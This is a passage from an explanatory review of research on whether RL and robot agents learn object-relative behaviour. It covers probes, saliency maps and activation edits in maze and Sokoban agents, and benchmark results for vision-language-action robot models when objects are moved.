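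In Amidar, Witty and colleagues trained another agent that made 50 random moves at the start of every training game, which took it to parts of the board it would otherwise have missed. On the edited boards, it earned almost twice the total reward of the original agent. When the researchers shifted an enemy, it did nearly as well as an agent trained on that change. Longer training on the unchanged game slightly reduced scores on the edited boards.

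When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, agents became much less likely to run past it in the test. The network and the reward were unchanged, so the earlier failure did not come from an inability to learn to go to coins. However, these agents had seen coins in all parts of the level during training, so the test used familiar kinds of layout.

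*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a stricter test. In training, the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level. The trained agent then collected coins placed anywhere in the level, including places where it had never seen one. CoinRun's centred view made this easier than it would be on a fixed board. The agent also started at the far left, as in training, so it never began with a coin behind it.

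## Looking inside trained networks

A CoinRun agent trained with coins only in the rightmost fifth of each level collected coins anywhere in the level. Something in its network must respond to coins, but its behaviour cannot show whether a single part does this everywhere or several separate parts happen to produce the same response. Examining the network is one way to get evidence on this question, which separates claim (b) from claim (c).

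Researchers can map which parts of the image affect the agent's choice, read facts about the scene from the network's activations, or change the activations and watch what the agent does. Changing the activations gives the strongest evidence because it tests whether the agent uses the information.

### Saliency maps

One way to make a saliency map (the "importance map" of the previous section) is to cover a small patch of the image at a time and measure how far the action probabilities move. Another is to calculate, for each pixel xᵢ,

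saliency of pixel i = | ∂π(a | x) / ∂xᵢ |

where π(a | x) is the probability of the chosen action a given the image x. A large value means that a slight change in the pixel would change this probability a great deal.

Suppose an agent in the collecting game moves right when a cross is three cells to its right, and covering the cross makes that move less likely. The map then marks the cross, whether the agent has learned to approach crosses, to approach any object, or to move right whenever that cell is occupied. These rules lead to different moves once the cross is somewhere else. The maps of Pong agents that marked the ball and both paddles were ambiguous in the same way.

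A map can also miss objects that the agent relies on. If there are two crosses to the right and either is enough to make the agent go right, covering them one at a time doesn't change what the agent does, so the map marks neither.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) compared saliency maps with the effects of counterfactual changes. They regard the maps as a source of hypotheses that still need testing. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, avoided such methods because they can depend on subjective interpretation.

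In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked for features inside networks trained to play CoinRun. They found features that people could recognise as game objects only in networks trained on enough different levels. This fits Cobbe and colleagues' finding that agents trained on few levels did much worse on new ones. A network can rely on the details of each level when there are few of them, but it does better to recognise the objects they share when there are many.

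However, an agent with a recognisable coin feature may not go to coins, since CoinRun agents can run past a coin that has moved. PPO, the usual training method for CoinRun, trains the network to predict future reward as well as to choose actions. In the original levels, a coin in view is a good sign that reward is near, so a coin detector helps with that prediction even if the agent doesn't use it to choose a direction.

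### What a probe can and cannot show

A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a named quantity, such as the column of the nearest cross, from a network's activations. The simplest kind is linear. It gives each possible answer k a score

lₖ = wₖ · g

where g is the list of activations and wₖ is a list of weights that the probe learns for that answer. The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction. The network itself doesn't change.

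A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the agent uses it. For example, an agent that always goes up may have a convolutional network whose first layers still respond to the edges of a cross. A probe could use those responses to find the cross's column almost perfectly, even though the cross's position has no effect on the agent's moves.

The image also contains the cross's position, so a powerful enough probe could recover it from the pixels alone. Researchers therefore keep their probes small and train similar ones on the raw input for comparison. If both kinds do equally well, the network has not made the information any easier to read.

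A linear probe's failure is ambiguous too, because the probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form. For example, in ForageWorld, the large grid world with food, water and predators, Simmons-Edler and colleagues gave their agents a memory of 512 numbers. In some experiments, they also trained the agents to predict their position relative to their starting point. With this training, a linear decoder could read an agent's position from its memory, and could decode positions 50 to 100 moves in the past or future better than chance.

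When agents were trained for reward alone, without this extra objective, a linear decoder recovered their position no better than chance. Having to find food and water again in an arena of 96 by 96 cells was evidently not enough to make the agents store their position in a form the decoder could read. They performed worse in large arenas, but their movement patterns hardly changed. They may have managed with less information about position, or stored it in a way that a linear decoder cannot detect.

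In another comparison, Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed 90% of the network's connections during training. This made position somewhat easier to decode but left the agents' performance about the same, so how easily a quantity can be decoded is a poor guide to how much it affects performance. The study is only indirectly relevant to approaching objects, because the researchers decoded the agent's own position and did not edit its memory to see how it would respond.

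### A maze agent that follows both cheese and a corner

Langosco and colleagues' maze networks provide more direct evidence, because they learned from pixels alone and other researchers have edited their activations. The team trained 15 networks, each on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps. The cheese was always in the top right-hand cell in network 1's training mazes, somewhere in the top-right two-by-two block in network 2's, and so on up to fifteen by fifteen. The networks were rewarded only for reaching the cheese.

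*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) focuses on network 5, which has 15 convolutional layers and about 3.5 million weights. In tests, where the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right-hand corner.

To find out what made the difference, they looked at mazes with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. They excluded mazes with cheese in the five-by-five training region, which left 5,239. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these. To do so it had to turn off the route to the corner, so this is better evidence that the agent responds to the object than CoinRun agents' accidental collisions with coins.

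Always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese was therefore right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using only three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right-hand corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these was larger, with the other two held constant. The effect of straight-line distance from the decision square is surprising because the discounted value of the cheese depends on the number of steps to it, so an agent with the best policy would ignore how close the cheese is through the walls. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby triggers the agent's pursuit of it.

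The evidence for this is fairly weak. Leaving out that distance lowers the model's accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%, and leaving out the number of steps lowers it to 81.9%. The two distances are strongly correlated (0.89), so their effects are hard to separate. Without the distance from the cheese to the corner, accuracy falls to 75.9%.

The other networks gave similar results. In all 13 networks from 3 to 15, cheese further from the corner or more steps away was less likely to attract the agent. Straight-line distance from the decision square had the expected effect in nine of them, no effect in three and the opposite effect in one. With networks 1 and 2, the agent never went after cheese outside the top-right five-by-five region. More varied placement in training therefore seems to have helped the agents respond to the cheese itself, but distance from the corner mattered even in network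 15.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

About halfway through network 5, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that lines up with the image. Mini and colleagues inspected these grids and found 11 channels whose activations depended on where the cheese was in the maze. Channel 55, for example, had a patch of positive values at the cheese's location.

To test whether the agent used these channels, they recorded the 11 channels' activations in a second maze and substituted them for the originals while the agent was in the first maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, activations from a maze with cheese in the same place should not change the agent's behaviour. Activations from a maze with cheese elsewhere should make the agent behave as if the cheese had moved.

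| What changed | Cheese in the same place in both mazes | Cheese in a different or random place |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely action at the decision square, 11 cheese channels | changed in 11% of cases | changed in 40% of cases |
| Average action probabilities over all squares, 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Average action probabilities over all squares, 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

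The first row, from 200 mazes, shows that the position in these channels often affects the agent's choice. But the channels must also carry something else, or the 11% would be close to zero. The other rows come from a second test on 30 mazes, where the difference was much smaller. This is partly expected, because most squares in a maze, unlike the decision square, offer only one sensible way forward. Mini and colleagues still call the result weaker than expected if the channels carried only the cheese's position.

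They also manually changed one of the 32,768 activations at that stage of the network. Setting this activation, in channel 55, to a large positive value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, even past the real cheese.

To measure this control, they removed the cheese and aimed the edit at each square in turn. For a target t steps away, they took the probability of the correct move at each step of the shortest path and calculated

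(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

The geometric mean of the step probabilities along a path allows a fair comparison between long and short paths. In 13-by-13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These figures are per-step averages, not success rates. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the agent would follow the whole path without a wrong move 1.3% of the time (0.647¹⁰), although it might still arrive after a detour. Real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese.

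The edits worked less well the further the target was from the route between the start and the top right-hand corner. When Mini and colleagues copied activations from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right instead. The same internal signal therefore has different effects in different places. This would not happen if the agent's choices depended only on the cheese, the walls and its own position relative to them.

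In another experiment, they calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding it. The vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two cells of its position in the first. The vector seems to encode cheese at a particular place in the image rather than a general tendency to seek cheese.

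They made a similar "corner vector" from mazes with and without an open path to the extreme top right. Adding it drew the agent towards the corner, and subtracting the cheese vector at the same time also made the agent ignore the cheese, so the two tendencies can be changed together. But adding the cheese vector did not make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner vector did not make it avoid the corner.

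These results show that the network has an internal marker for an object, and that this marker moves with the object and influences the agent's behaviour. They do not establish claim (b), because the marker gives the cheese's absolute position in the image. Later layers still have to combine this with the agent's position and the walls, and Mini and colleagues did not work out how.

### Reading a Sokoban agent's plans

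In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. A wrong push can make the puzzle impossible, so it helps to plan ahead. Bush and colleagues studied a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) agent on eight-by-eight boards with four boxes and four targets. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no separate model for predicting the effects of its actions.

For each square of the board, the agent received seven numbers describing what was there, so it did not have to learn to recognise boxes from pixels. Nobody gave it offsets, routes or sub-tasks. The network has three layers, each with a memory that stores 32 numbers per square. It updates these memories three times before each move, and each update is called a tick. The agent trained for 250 million moves.

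Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent that plans in Sokoban would keep track of two facts about each square:

- Agent approach direction: whether the agent will step onto the square later in the game and, if so, from which direction it will next do so.
- Box push direction: whether the agent will push a box off the square later in the game and, if so, in which direction it will next do so.

Each can take five values: up, down, left, right and never. They describe future events, so the researchers could label the squares only after the agent had finished the game.

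Each main probe had only 160 weights and received the 32 numbers for one square at a time. It applied the same weights to every square of the board. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000. They also trained probes that received the memory for a three-by-three block of squares, and control probes that received only the raw input.

Most squares have the value "never", so a probe that always gave this answer would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used macro F1, which averages a separate score for each of the five values. Each score is

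F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For "up", for example, precision is the share of the probe's "up" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of real "up" squares that the probe finds. A probe that always answered "never" would have a macro F1 of at most 0.2. The table gives the scores for the second layer of the network, averaged over the five values.

| Prediction | Memory, one square | Raw input, one square | Memory, 3 × 3 squares | Raw input, 3 × 3 squares |
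|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Box push direction | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

Adding the neighbouring squares as input improved the control probes a great deal but barely improved those that read the agent's memory. The network therefore stores most of the information about what will happen on a square at the matching position in its memory. Simpler probes that predicted only whether the agent would use a square, not the direction, scored just slightly higher, so the memory also includes the directions.

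The control is easy to beat, because no probe could work out a route across the board from one square, or even nine. The comparison shows that the network has related each square to the rest of the board and stored the result locally, but not that the result would be hard to calculate from the whole board.

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes changed from tick to tick. Some grew forward from a box, others backward from a target, and several could grow at once. In one example, the first route would have blocked a corridor with a box, and a longer route that worked replaced it over the next few ticks.

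The agent could also form plans on boards with more boxes and targets than it had seen in training. When a new wall blocked its route, it planned another. When the removal of a wall opened a shorter route, it changed its plan in three of Bush and colleagues' five examples. This is some evidence that the agent can combine familiar parts in new ways, as the second half of claim (c) requires, but these are selected examples on handmade boards.

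Other tests measured how plans improve with time. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 ticks of computation before it could move. Across 1,000 games, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour became more accurate over those ticks. In *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that such agents also play better with extra time before they act.

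Another set of boards had a corridor with a box and a target at the far end. Pushing a nearby box onto the target at the entrance would block the corridor. The agent solved at least half the boards without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but when it was 14 squares long, the agent had to wait three moves first to solve that many. A plan that spreads backward from the far end of the corridor, a few squares at a time, would produce this pattern.

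### Changing the plan

The probes also gave Bush and colleagues a way to edit the agent's memory. A probe's weights wₖ for a value such as "never" point in a particular direction in the space of 32 numbers. If the network uses the same direction, adding those weights to the memory for a square should change the plan there:

new memory for the square = old memory + wₖ

They tested this on 200 boards where the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and normally took the short one. They added the "never" weights to squares on the short path, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long path. Another 200 boards offered a short and a long way to push a box. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the puzzle by the longer route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random weights of similar size.

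| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the long path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Same edit, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent pushes the box the long way | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Same edit, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The agent's routes were easier to change than the boxes' routes, but the learned weights did much better than random ones in both cases. Results varied widely between sets of random weights. They averaged about 30% in most conditions, which shows that merely disturbing the memory can sometimes push the agent onto the longer route.

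The researchers repeated the "never" edit at every move, but stopped the directional edit once the agent had taken the first step of the long path or pushed the box. Without the "never" edits, the success rate fell, especially for the agent's own path. The edits therefore worked partly by closing off the short route.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether editing the agent's memory could make it plan well, which may be harder than making it choose a worse route. They used 200 boards with corridors, none of which the agent could solve without extra time. In some trials, they edited the memory to indicate that the agent would step into the corridor's entrance, and in others that it would push the nearby box out of the way. Both kinds of edit allowed the agent to solve boards it otherwise failed. Random damage would be unlikely to do this so reliably.

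The effect of the edits depended on the layer. In layer 2, editing the agent's path worked very well, while editing the box's route did no better than random weights. In layer 3, editing the box's route was much more effective than editing the agent's path. A probe alone would not have revealed this difference, because it could decode both the path and the route from every layer.

The Sokoban results come closer than the maze results to the single shared part in claim (c). The same list of 32 weights represents "a box will leave this square upward" on any square of the board, and adding it changes the agent's behaviour. The plan consists of local instructions that join into routes, so the agent can reuse the same encoding across many of them. However, the direction at each square depends on the walls and the other boxes, and the plan is not a rule for approaching the nearest box.

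### Built-in structure and the choice of cases

Part of this sharing comes from the convolutional layers in both networks, which apply the same filters everywhere and preserve the layout of the board. This design does not determine which objects a network detects or how it responds to them. Through reward, one network learned to mark cheese and the other learned to mark the future movements of boxes.

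In ForageWorld, by contrast, the agents' memory is a single list of numbers with no built-in correspondence to places. The researchers could read position from this memory only when they trained the agents to predict it. The tasks differ too much for a controlled comparison, but this difference suggests that the layout of a network's memory affects how easily local representations arise.

Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet (a deep network without memory) that plays Sokoban, and preliminary results for a DRC agent in a simple version of Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

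The maze network is the stronger example for agents without a symbolic prior, because the Sokoban agent received the contents of each square directly. The maze network learned from pixels and reward a movable representation of an object that affects its behaviour, but it also learned a habit of heading for one corner. An agent can therefore have part of a reusable rule and still depend on location.

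Examining a few networks is not enough to establish how often this happens. If only 22% of trained networks had active object representations of this kind, two networks chosen at random would both have them about 5% of the time. Finding them in two networks out of two would therefore be compatible with a fairly low rate.

The researchers also chose these networks deliberately. Mini and colleagues picked a network known to pursue the wrong goal in a game that is easy to visualise, and Bush and colleagues picked a type of agent that already behaved as if it planned. Mini and colleagues report editing the activations of only one of the 15 maze networks.

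## Robot and language-model agents built on pretrained models

Most of the networks in the earlier experiments started with random weights, so they could learn about objects only from the game they were playing. Robot researchers now often start from a large network already trained on images and text from the internet and on recordings of many robots. This training data includes cups and plates in many different arrangements, so the network might be able to pick up a cup in a new place without learning this from reward.

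Tests that move the objects give little support to this hope. But most of the models tested learned by imitating demonstrations, so they serve only as a comparison for reinforcement learners. The most direct evidence comes from a model that researchers trained on the same task with both imitation and reinforcement learning.

### How a vision-language-action model learns

A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot. OpenVLA, a widely used example, has about 7.5 billion parameters. Pretrained vision networks convert the current image into a form that a language model, Llama 2, can process together with the instruction. Each movement consists of a few numbers, such as how far the gripper should move in each direction. OpenVLA divides the range of each number into 256 bins, and the language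 model outputs a bin as it would output a word.

Developers first train the model on demonstrations from many robots and then tune it for a particular task. If they tune it on demonstrations, training reduces

−(sum over steps t of log π(a*ₜ | o*ₜ, l))

where o*ₜ is the image at step t of a demonstration, a*ₜ is the demonstrator's action and l is the instruction. The model simply learns to make the demonstrator's actions more likely. If they tune it by reward, the robot acts for itself, and training reduces

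−(sum over steps t of Aₜ log π(aₜ | oₜ, l))

Here aₜ is the robot's own action, and Aₜ estimates how much better that action turned out than the policy's usual behaviour in the same situation. Actions with a positive Aₜ become more likely and those with a negative Aₜ less likely.

Learning from demonstrations and learning by reward differ in the images the model trains on, as well as in the weights they put on actions. Demonstrations usually show competent runs, so a model that drifts slightly off course can end up in a situation that no demonstration covers, where it makes further errors. A robot that learns by reward gets into such situations during training and can learn how to recover.

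### One task, tuned both ways

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, compared the two methods on a simulated arm that had to put an object on a yellow plate. The reward was 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it on the plate. OpenVLA initially did badly at this task, so they trained it on 140 demonstrations before tuning it by reward. The demonstrations roughly halved the practice it needed, but the model eventually earned about as much reward without them.

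For the other version, a motion-planning program produced up to 64,000 demonstrations. Performance stopped improving at about 16,000, so the researchers used the model trained on that many.

Training used 16 objects and 16 table surfaces, with the object and plate at random positions inside a rectangle. Each test then changed the positions or movements in one of three ways. The table shows how often each version completed the task.

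| Test | Tuned on demonstrations | Tuned by reward |
|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as in training | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| Object and plate in a larger frame around the rectangle | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| Arm starts in a random pose | 33.9% | 79.7% |
| Object jumps to a new place at the fifth step | 28.6% | 74.5% |

An arm that followed a memorised path would usually miss an object that had just jumped elsewhere, so the reward-tuned model's 74.5% success rate is good evidence that it kept responding to the object's current position. This supports only part of claim (b), because the model could still have learned a separate response for each region of the table. Its success rate fell by 13 points when the positions were outside the training rectangle, which might reflect such region-by-region learning. But the outer positions may also be harder to reach, and distinguishing the two explanations would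 require a model trained on those positions.

Reward tuning's robustness advantage over demonstration tuning was largest when positions or movements changed. It did not extend to unfamiliar table surfaces, where the reward-tuned model lost 10% of its success rate and the demonstration-tuned model lost 8%. Liu and colleagues found a likely reason for the advantage in the training runs. The reward-tuned arm had moved through more of the workspace and held its gripper at more angles, while the demonstrations clustered along the planner's paths. In one example, the demonstration-tuned arm continued its movement after the object had shifted, probably because no demonstration contained such a mishap.

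The benefit may therefore come from the variety of situations that trial and error produces. Demonstrations that included mistakes and recoveries might provide some of that benefit too. The researchers acknowledge that people's demonstrations could be more varied than those from their planner. They also tested only one task, in simulation.

### Starting reward training from demonstrations

In *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) reran this experiment and added versions that combine the two methods. They tuned a model on only 2,000 demonstrations and stopped training early, yet it did slightly better than the original demonstration-tuned model. The last column of the table averages the tests that change positions or movements.

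| Training | Same conditions as in training | Changed positions or movements |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 82% | 46% |
| Reward, 1 million steps | 75% | 67% |
| Reward, 2 million steps | 92% | 82% |
| Demonstrations, then reward for 1 million steps | 87% | 51% |
| Reward for 1 million steps, with temporary guidance | 93% | 79% |

After a million steps of reward tuning, the model that had first been tuned on demonstrations scored 12 points higher in the training conditions than the model tuned on reward alone, but 16 points lower when positions or movements changed.

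Training with rewards can therefore leave much of an imitated habit in place, at least for a while. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that the adapter, a small set of added weights and the only ones trained in these experiments, becomes harder to change once it closely fits the demonstrations. Another possible reason is that a model that already succeeds in most training episodes has less to gain from moving differently.

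The version with temporary guidance avoided this problem. It did not start from the demonstration-tuned weights, but for the first 300,000 steps its training loss included the extra term

β × KL(π_ref ‖ π)

where KL measures how far the policy's action probabilities depart from those of the demonstration-tuned model, π_ref. The weight β stayed constant for 100,000 steps and then shrank to zero. With this guidance, the model did almost as well after one million steps as plain reward tuning did after two million. The demonstrations made learning faster without tying the final policy to their paths. Most of the results average just two training runs, and some come from a single run.

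### Benchmarks that move the objects

LIBERO is a popular collection of 130 simulated robot-arm tasks, with 50 human demonstrations of each. Its standard test repeats the training tasks with starting positions changed by amounts people can hardly see. Many models succeed more than 90% of the time, but such small changes make this weak evidence even for claim (a).

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes one thing at a time: the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings. In the main position test, objects swap places. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) collected the results in the next table from the benchmark's public leaderboard and added those of its own model, also called RageVLA. All four models learned these tasks from demonstrations.

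| Model | Parameters | Appearance or wording changed | Objects swapped | Mean over all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7.5 billion | 95% | 0% | 52% |
| π0 | 3.3 billion | 90% | 0% | 44% |
| π0.5 | 3.3 billion | 96% | 21% | 53% |
| RageVLA | 0.21 billion | 83% | 59% | 72% |

Size alone does not make a model adapt to where objects are placed. MolmoAct, an even larger model with 8.1 billion parameters, had an average success rate below 2% when objects swapped places. Pretraining on more varied data may explain why π0.5 did better than π0, but π0.5 still failed about four fifths of the tests.

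When these models fail, they seem to be replaying learned routes. When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm still reached for where it usually stood and grasped at the air. When they put a tin of soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup, though the instruction still asked for salad dressing. Replacing the instruction with random letters hardly changed the movement. In another example, a model could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but failed when one instruction asked for both. It had learned both sub-tasks but not how to combine them, which is the second half of claim (c).

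*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark, with about 10,000 test tasks. Changing the layout lowered scores much less than in LIBERO-PRO. For example, π0 scored 94.2% on the original tasks and 70.4% with a changed layout, compared with 0% when objects swapped places in LIBERO-PRO.

The two benchmarks make different changes. A layout change in LIBERO-Plus either adds unfamiliar objects or alters the target's position and orientation, but it keeps the spatial relations named in the instruction, such as "next to the cookie box". An arm that replays its training motion can still succeed if the only change is an extra object elsewhere on the table. When Fei and colleagues measured the effects of added objects and target movement separately, the performance of several models, including π0, fell only a little with extra objects but a great deal when the target moved.

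They also found signs that models were not using the goal in their instructions. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, did about as well on one group of ten tasks with a blank instruction as with the real one. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell almost to zero, and the arm often fetched the original object. The model could evidently infer a familiar goal from the scene, so it did not need the instruction to do well on the standard tasks.

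*ΔWAM* (2026) describes a model that learns from demonstrations to predict both future video and actions, and its results with changed layouts are uneven. It scored 98.2% on the original LIBERO tasks but only 58.4% on the layout changes in LIBERO-Plus, although it handled image noise and new starting poses for the arm very well. π0.5 scored 85.7% on the same layout changes, so the low score is not typical of current models. The method does not always show this weakness, since on a separate benchmark for two-armed robots the *ΔWAM* model scored 92.2% on the original tasks and 91.3% with changed layouts.

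### Reward tuning on the standard layouts

LIBERO-Plus tested RIPT-VLA, a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained further with a reward for completing the standard LIBERO tasks. The extra training did not help it cope with changed layouts, which suggests that reward is not enough to make a model follow the objects. When layouts changed, RIPT-VLA's score fell from 97.5% to 76.5%, while OpenVLA-OFT's fell from 97.1% to 77.1%. On the final version of the benchmark, both scored 74.2% on layout changes.

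This differs from Liu and colleagues' result, where reward tuning helped a great deal with moved objects. Their training varied the objects' positions over a whole area of the table, whereas the standard LIBERO tasks barely change them. Theory predicts this difference, since a memorised route works well when the layout is nearly fixed. But the comparison isn't clean, because OpenVLA-OFT already succeeded at 97% of the standard tasks, so RIPT-VLA could gain little extra reward and was probably under little pressure to change.

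Training on more varied demonstrations can help, even without a reward. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations with altered scenes, and its score on layout changes rose from 68.7% to 77.6%. The improvement was much larger when the camera moved, from 55.6% to 92.8%.

### Means that favour replayed motions

OpenVLA averaged 52% on LIBERO-PRO, although it never succeeded when objects swapped places or the task changed. Singh and Kanjilal explain that changing an object's colour or the wording of an instruction leaves the correct movement the same. A model that replayed its training motions perfectly would therefore get 40% from these two of the five kinds of change alone. The failure is hard to see from the mean, as it is in the collecting game when results are averaged over mostly familiar boards.

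They therefore also report an average over only the position and task tests. On this measure OpenVLA scores 0%, π0.5 scores 11% and RageVLA scores 55%. Part of the gap between π0.5 and RageVLA may come from how people ran the benchmark. Some evaluation software gives the model the old instruction but checks whether it achieved the new goal. In an independent test with the correct instruction, π0.5 succeeded on 26% of the changed tasks instead of about 1%. Singh and Kanjilal report this figure themselves, and RageVLA's 52% on those tasks is still twice as high.

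RageVLA also learned by imitation, but from demonstrations that its designers had rearranged. They moved and rotated the objects and calculated where the gripper should go by

new gripper pose = (new object pose) × (old object pose)⁻¹ × (old gripper pose)

A pose is a position and an orientation. The right-hand part of the formula gives the gripper's pose relative to the object, and multiplying by the object's new pose gives the gripper's pose in the new scene. If the gripper came down from 10 centimetres above a bowl in the original demonstration, it does the same wherever the bowl is placed. The designers ran each new demonstration in the simulator and kept only the successful ones, which gave them 132,610 for training.

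The demonstrations therefore already contained object-relative movements. The model also received a list of the objects' types, positions and orientations, which a separate vision network extracted from the camera image. This symbolic prior is much like that of SRL+CS, but the positions are absolute, so the model had to learn how to relate them to the gripper. Its good results show what imitation can achieve with such help, but they are little evidence of what a model would learn from reward.

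Singh and Kanjilal then tested whether the model used the list. They gave each object on the list the position and orientation of another, but left the camera images unchanged. In a separate test, they removed the list. The table shows success rates on ten tasks, with each rate measured over 200 episodes.

| List of objects | Original layouts | Swapped layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.5% | 96.5% |
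| Removed | 96.5% | 69% |
| Positions shuffled | 21.5% | 3% |

The fall to 21.5% is strong evidence that the list affects the arm's movements, because an arm that replayed a route without using the list would have kept succeeding in the original layouts. Singh and Kanjilal draw the stronger conclusion that the model computes its actions from the list. A success rate cannot fully establish this, because it does not show whether the arm went to the false position. The shuffled list also contradicted the images, which never happened in training, and this may have disrupted the arm.

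Removing the list is not a good control for this, since the designers sometimes hid it during training to make the model rely on it less. Recording where the gripper went would be more informative. If the gripper usually closed at the false position listed for the requested object, the model must have been following the list.

When the target was moved 28 centimetres from its usual place along one axis of the table, RageVLA succeeded 86.5% of the time and π0.5 succeeded 10.5% of the time. At the same distance along the other axis, RageVLA succeeded 49.5% of the time. Some of those failures were unavoidable because the benchmark had moved the basket off the table in one of the ten tasks. RageVLA succeeded in only 55% of the remaining episodes, so its response to an object still depended on where the object was.

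The comparison with π0.5 does not show which part of the design mattered, because RageVLA differed in both training data and input. The results also come from one training run by the company that built the model. A larger version, with almost three times as many parameters in the part that produces the actions, raised the overall mean only from 72% to 73%.

### Using a skill on a different object

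*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested a real robot arm on skills swapped between objects. The arm learned from 16 demonstrations each of rotating a carrot and moving a banana back by five centimetres. The objects' positions varied. The researchers then asked it to rotate the banana or move the carrot back, and repeated the experiment with three other pairs of tasks.

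A model could earn one point each for going to the right object, using the right skill and completing the task. π0.5 earned 95.8% of the available points on the familiar combinations but only 38.2% on the exchanged ones. A model that always went to the right object but never used the right skill would get 33.3%, so most of π0.5's points on the exchanged combinations came from finding the object. The arm usually went to the banana and then used the skill it had learned for bananas.

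The reason is that the object always predicted the skill in the tuning data, so an arm could match every demonstration without using the word "rotate". Earlier training on a large amount of other robot data did not stop π0.5 from learning this shortcut.

Tsagkas and colleagues built a model called w²VLA that separates the location of an object from the skill to be applied to it. A frozen pretrained network marks where the named object is in the image, and the part that controls the arm receives this location first and then the skill. During training, the researchers hid the detailed visual features half the time, so the model could not always infer the skill from the object's appearance. The model earned 95.1% of the points on familiar combinations of object and skill and 91.7% on exchanged ones. The researchers tried training without hiding the features on only one pair of tasks, where the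 score on exchanged combinations fell from 94.4% to 58.3%.

This is good evidence for the second half of claim (c), although the model again learned by imitation and its designers decided in advance to separate location from skill. It does not show that the model had a general rule for approaching objects. In a later test on LIBERO, where the simulator supplied the objects' outlines, the model's success rate fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved. Tsagkas and colleagues explain that the model had learned which movement goes with each location in the image, which holds only for the camera position used in training.

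### Language models that write the robot's program

A language model can also control a robot without learning any movements. ASPIRE, which Singh and Kanjilal discuss for comparison, uses a large language model to write a program for each task. The program can call existing tools that find objects, calculate their geometry and plan the arm's path. The language model tests its program on practice layouts, corrects errors and saves the fixes that work in a library for later tasks.

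With its strongest language model, ASPIRE comes close to complete success on the position and task changes in LIBERO-PRO. Its scores are not directly comparable with those in the table because it used its own layouts and received extra information about depth and the outlines of objects. In a comparison on ten tasks, preparing ASPIRE for each task took about an hour and cost $12 to $18 with the two most successful language models.

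A program that looks up the bowl's position and then plans a path to it will work for a bowl anywhere within reach, provided that the tools work correctly. The library also makes reuse explicit, since anyone can read which routine the program calls. But ASPIRE changes no network weights and does not learn from reward as the agents in the earlier experiments did. The tools supply the objects and their positions, and the language model writes the plan, as people did for Nouri and colleagues' grid-world agent.
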